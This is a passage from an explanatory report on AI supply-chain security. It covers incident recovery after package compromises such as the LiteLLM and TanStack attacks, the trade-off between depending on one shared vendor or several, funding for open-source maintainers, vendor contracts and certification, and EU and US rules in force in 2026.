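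Outsiders have checked some of these protections, but little of what they found is public. Auditors have certified Anthropic against general standards such as ISO 27001, which covers how an organisation manages information security. Other outside reviewers assessed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested what Anthropic called important improvements. The public cannot tell from either the certifications or the review whether a capable attacker could steal the model weights.

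In April 2026 Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in its governance, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. No published independent test appears to place any leading laboratory at a particular RAND level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading laboratories at about level 3, but that is a commentator's estimate.

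The same article describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to use Mythos Preview, a powerful model that the company had released to only a few organisations. Unauthorised use of a model is much less serious than theft of its weights, but Anthropic's limits on outgoing data could not have prevented it, because the group could use the model without copying the weights.

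### Recovering from a compromise

Uninstalling a malicious package does not undo what it did. The TanStack worm, for example, left copies of itself in other programs' settings folders, which npm does not touch, according to Security Boulevard (2026). The attacker also keeps any credentials the malware sent out. According to Hunt.io, attackers using TeamPCP's servers deployed ransomware from late March 2026 with credentials their earlier tools had stolen.

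The company should first disconnect the machine from every network but normally leave it switched on, because some evidence may exist only in memory. It should also isolate the developer's accounts, since an attacker can use a stolen login session from anywhere. After the TanStack attack, OpenAI isolated the affected accounts, ended their sessions and restricted its own software releases while it investigated.

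The company has to isolate an infected machine before revoking certain tokens. The Tensorlake malware could erase files if someone revoked a stolen GitHub token, so Mishcon de Reya advises removing the malware's token-monitoring program first. Waiting is also risky, because thieves sometimes use stolen keys within minutes. The warning concerns GitHub tokens, so the company could revoke cloud and AI-provider keys immediately from a clean computer, unless researchers find that the malware monitors those too. If the infected machine is a temporary build server with nothing worth saving, the company can revoke all the credentials immediately.

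Next, investigators should preserve evidence by copying the machine's memory and disk and saving logs from the company's code host and cloud accounts. In October, the LiteLLM attacker deleted the records of the malicious workflow runs. Deleting a temporary build machine also destroys the evidence on it, so companies should store logs elsewhere as each job runs. Good records can reduce uncertainty, as they did when OpenAI assessed the risk to its signing certificate after the Axios attack.

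The company then revokes and replaces every credential that the malware could have reached, even those it is not known to have taken. Staff should do this from a clean computer, or the malware may steal the replacements. Creating a new key does not necessarily disable the old one. Staff can quickly check by trying the old key and confirming that the service rejects it. This check would have exposed LiteLLM's mistake in May.

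The company should rebuild the affected machines from trusted sources before anyone puts the new credentials on them, because investigators who clean them by hand may miss a file. Developers also have to discard old caches and container images, or they may release a "fixed" version with the same malware, as Ultralytics did. They may need to check older releases as well. After the March attack, LiteLLM examined its last 20 versions, and Veria Labs independently reviewed them, according to Dholakia and Jaff.

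If the malware could have reached a signing key, the company should stop using that key immediately and create a new one after the rebuild. It should do this even without evidence of misuse, as OpenAI did with its certificates twice in 2026.

Finally, the company must tell its users what to do. It should send a first warning as soon as it can name the affected versions, without waiting for the investigation to finish, because the malware can reach more machines every hour. A useful notice also gives the times of exposure and lists the credentials that users should replace. In March LiteLLM published hashes of the releases it had checked, along with scripts written by volunteers to search build pipelines for the malicious versions.

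A warning about a compromise should not depend on an account the attacker may control. BoostSecurity Labs found that someone had used the LiteLLM maintainer's compromised account to suppress the disclosure of the March attack.

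## Dependence on shared vendors, standards and law

A developer can isolate its machines and replace its keys, but it cannot redesign the services it shares with others. GitHub, for example, makes people log in again before they change certain sensitive settings. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains that this check does not apply to the kind of token the attacker stole from LiteLLM in October. Only GitHub can change that, and doing so would protect all its customers.

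### Diversity or concentration

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that a society which runs nearly all its computers on Microsoft Windows could lose them all at once. A spare server can take over when a random fault breaks the first, but identical spares do not help against an attack that works on every copy. An organisation needs different kinds of systems to defend against that. A trade group that had campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust cases published the paper, but the argument would apply to any dominant product.

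Buyers have little reason to avoid this danger on their own. Freedom to Tinker (2004) pointed out that people who adopt a popular product weigh the extra risk to themselves but ignore the risk they add for its other users.

One argument for concentration is that it saves money. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Aucsmith replied that an airline standardises its fleet because that makes the aircraft cheaper to buy and maintain. It does not buy as many types as possible in case one has a design fault. ACM Queue adds that owners might be able to look after all their computers if the machines are alike.

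Schneier had co-written the 2003 report, but he accepted much of this in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He thought one system in expert hands was far safer than two in less expert hands. He also doubted that computers running the same software are as alike as plants of one variety. The Storm worm, for example, infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because their settings, networks and antivirus software differed.

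*Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity* (Rich, 2010) notes that diversity also gives attackers more to attack. Whether a second supplier helps therefore depends on what the developer fears. Suppose each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, and each holds a copy of the same secret.

| | Chance that attackers compromise every supplier, so work stops | Chance that they compromise at least one, so the secret leaks |
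|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 10% | 10% |
| Two independent suppliers | 1% | 19% |
| Two suppliers that share a tool | 5.3% | 14.7% |

In the last row, attackers have a 5 per cent chance of compromising both suppliers through a tool they share. Each supplier's other weaknesses bring its total risk back to 10 per cent. The chance of losing both is then more than five times what it would be if they were independent. Thapa and colleagues call this common-mode risk, meaning that organisations that appear independent can fail together because they rely on the same AI supply chain.

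The attacks of March 2026 hit suppliers that a customer might have considered independent. TeamPCP compromised Trivy and KICS, security scanners from different companies, within days of each other. A customer who ran both for safety could have received malware from both. According to Datadog Security Labs, the group repeated the same pattern against GitHub Actions, package registries and developer tools at more than one vendor. LiteLLM's customers can also use several model providers and still depend on LiteLLM as their only gateway.

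Differences in how customers installed LiteLLM protected many of them, including users of the official Docker image in March and of the private enterprise release in October. This supports Schneier's point about computers that run the same software. Such differences also cost far less than maintaining a second gateway.

The same incidents also show the advantage of a large central supplier. PyPI stopped all new installations from its registry with one quarantine. Wang says LiteLLM learned of the October attack shortly before 13:00 UTC, about 50 minutes after Lidor Machluf had reported it. It was before six in the morning in California, and the malicious Docker images stayed up longer because the company had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry. A larger supplier would probably have had someone on duty. Large suppliers can still be compromised, however, and in 2026 attackers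 published malicious versions of Microsoft's own Python packages.

On this evidence, relying on a few shared providers works best for services such as registries, which can protect everyone quickly and need to hold few secrets. It is much riskier for gateways and data vendors, where one intrusion exposes many customers' secrets.

### Who pays for shared code

XZ Utils depended on one unpaid volunteer. Suppose a second maintainer would have cost $150,000 a year and saved each of 2,500 companies $1,000 a year in expected losses. Together, the companies would have saved $2.5 million a year by spending $150,000. But any company that paid alone would have lost $149,000, so each would have had reason to wait for another to pay. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of its customers, 60 per cent of maintainers said they were unpaid.

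AI companies have begun to fund open-source security. In January 2026 Anthropic announced $1.5 million over two years for the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, partly for tools that automatically review every upload. Three months earlier, the foundation had given up a US government grant of the same size because its terms would have restricted the foundation's diversity programmes. In March 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and others gave $12.5 million to open-source security projects run by the Linux Foundation. In April Anthropic donated another $4 million and offered up to $100 million in credits to use its Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws.

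Published results so far are mostly counts of flaws found or projects enrolled. There appears to be no published comparison of attacks on funded and unfunded projects. Searching code for flaws does little to prevent attacks like those on Axios, TanStack and LiteLLM, which relied on stolen credentials and badly configured workflows. It can also make maintainers' work harder. The maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 after receiving too many worthless ones, many written with AI.

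The money might do more good paying people to act on warnings, because PyPI took far longer to quarantine LiteLLM's October release than security companies took to spot it.

Some AI companies have hired maintainers by buying their employers. In December 2025, Anthropic bought Bun, which makes a tool for running JavaScript. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Astral, which makes the Python installer uv. This gives the maintainers salaries, but rival AI developers now depend on Anthropic and OpenAI for tools their engineers use.

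Nor does money guarantee security. LiteLLM is a company with paying customers, and it had hired Mandiant and Veria Labs before the October attack.

### What customers can demand of vendors

People who install a free package usually have no contract with its author, and most open-source licences disclaim liability. Paying customers can negotiate, and four demands would address weaknesses seen in the 2026 attacks.

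The first is prompt notice. A contract can require the vendor to report a suspected breach within 24 hours, for example, and to name the affected dates, data and credentials as it learns them. A deadline that starts only when the vendor confirms a breach is much weaker, because confirmation can take months, as it did at Mercor.

Customers should also limit what the vendor stores by setting a deletion date for each kind of data, and apply the same terms to subcontractors.

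Audit rights let a customer examine the vendor's logs and test results, or send in its own testers. They help only if the customer uses them. A large cloud provider is unlikely to let thousands of customers inspect it separately, so most receive a standard report.

Finally, customers need a tested exit plan. For example, a company that uses LiteLLM could switch off its gateway for a day and send requests directly to two model providers. It might discover that the only working copies of its provider keys are inside the gateway.

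Customers' bargaining power varies. Meta could stop working with Mercor, but Amazon will probably refuse if a start-up asks it to rewrite their cloud contract.

### A certified supplier, breached twice

Many vendors answer security questions with a completed questionnaire or a certificate. When attackers compromised LiteLLM in March, its website advertised ISO 27001 certification and a SOC 2 Type 2 report, according to TechInformed. In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's security controls after testing them over a period of time.

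A start-up called Delve had handled that certification work. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* reports a whistleblower's allegations that Delve fabricated evidence and produced fraudulent audit reports. Delve disputes this and says independent auditors issue the final reports. LiteLLM's certifications may have been unreliable, so the March breach is unclear evidence about how well certification works in general.

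The October breach is a better test. After March, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would recertify with a different compliance firm, Vanta, and independent auditors. On 8 September, the company announced the result in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, which says an independent auditor validated the report and suggests that customers use it in vendor reviews. Attackers published malware through LiteLLM's release pipeline 43 days later.

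An honest auditor could easily have missed the causes. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule in the week of the attack, so a September report could not have covered the change. Wang calls the Agent Platform, where the attacker found the owner's token, an experimental project, and it is not publicly known whether the auditor examined it. An auditor who tested the release repository's restriction on who could approve changes would have found it effective. Wang says the attacker first tried to get a malicious change approved there and failed because few people could approve it, then used the owner's token to bypass the restriction.

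Questionnaires have a similar weakness, because they ask about policy rather than practice. In September LiteLLM could have answered, perhaps in good faith, that it revokes exposed keys, even though its leaked master key still worked. A customer would learn more by asking for the most recently exposed key and proof that the service now rejects it. Mondaq recommends asking which systems a SOC 2 report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since, and how independent the auditor was.

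### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Legal force | Who it covers | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Binding | Makers, importers and distributors of software and connected devices on the EU market | Secure design, security updates, checks on outside components, incident reports | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
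| EU AI Act, security of general-purpose models | Binding | Providers of the most powerful models on the EU market | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure; report serious incidents | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for those models | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance | Companies that sign | Set a security goal and meet it | July 2025 |
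| NIST SP 800-218A | Guidance | Developers and buyers of AI models | Recommended practices | July 2024 |
| US federal software purchasing | Binding where a contract requires it | Vendors to federal agencies | Vary by agency | Government-wide requirement ended in January 2026 |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Binding | Financial firms and their critical technology suppliers | Supplier registers, contract terms, inspections | Since 17 January 2025 |

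The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to regulating package compromises. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month of the notification for an incident. Manufacturers must also warn affected users. Those that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

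The law counts an incident as severe if it introduces malicious code into a product. The October attack on LiteLLM fits this definition and came less than six weeks after the reporting duty began. However, the law may not have covered the affected release, because it exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. LiteLLM's maker gives that version away but sells an enterprise edition, and authorities or courts will have to decide whether the law covers such cases.

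Security researchers objected in 2023 that rapid reporting would give governments a collection of unfixed flaws, which spies could use or steal. Open-source developers feared liability for code they give away. Legislators responded by exempting non-commercial projects and creating lighter duties, without fines, for foundations that support open-source software. The law also largely leaves out standalone online services. Another EU law, NIS2, covers many cloud and managed service providers, but it does not list data-labelling companies, such as Mercor, among its categories.

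The AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for models with systemic risk, but does not define "adequate". It presumes systemic risk based on the amount of computing used to train a model. Companies that sign the code of practice must state which attackers their security is meant to withstand, including criminals and insiders, and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. A fair objection is that each company largely sets its own security goal. These provisions also apply to the model's developer, so a supplier such as LiteLLM has no obligation under them, however many developers depend on it.

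NIST, the US standards agency, published SP 800-218A to add AI-specific advice to its general guide to secure software development. It recommends checking training data for poisoning before use, restricting access to model weights, and verifying the origin and integrity of models obtained from others. The guidance is voluntary and sets no pass mark. Current methods also can't reliably do everything it recommends, such as detecting a well-hidden backdoor, so a company could follow it carefully and still use a sabotaged model.

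US federal purchasing rules have become weaker. After the SolarWinds attack, a 2021 executive order led the government to require vendors to attest that they followed secure development practices. The White House budget office withdrew that requirement in January 2026 and left each agency to set its own. It said the process put paperwork ahead of security, and most attestations did rely on vendors' own assessments. But a vendor could face legal action for a false statement, and a common requirement gave the government more bargaining power than agencies have on their own. Congress did, however, tell the Defense Department in December 2025 to develop security standards for the AI it buys, including protection against supply-chain attacks.

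European financial regulation is a possible model for overseeing shared AI suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and insurers to keep a register of their technology suppliers. For important services, it requires contracts with audit rights and exit plans, so small banks do not have to negotiate for these. In November 2025 regulators named 19 suppliers as critical, including Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and Microsoft. They can inspect these suppliers on behalf of the whole sector and impose daily penalties on those that refuse to cooperate. AI developers that sell to banks may already have to accept some of the contract terms.

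A similar regime could inspect GitHub or Hugging Face once on behalf of all the AI developers that use them. The financial regime has been slow, and its first list of critical suppliers came almost three years after the law was adopted. Regulators' recommendations to those suppliers are not directly binding, although authorities can make financial firms stop using a supplier as a last resort. Listing might also steer customers towards the largest suppliers and increase the concentration that the regime is meant to manage.

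Inspections and fines would work badly for small open-source projects. Lasse Collin, who maintained XZ Utils in his spare time, had no compliance staff to answer inspectors and no revenue to base a fine on. For projects like his, regulators would have to place the duty on the companies that use the code. The Cyber Resilience Act takes a step in that direction, as it will require manufacturers that find and fix a flaw in an outside component to share the fix with the component's maintainer.
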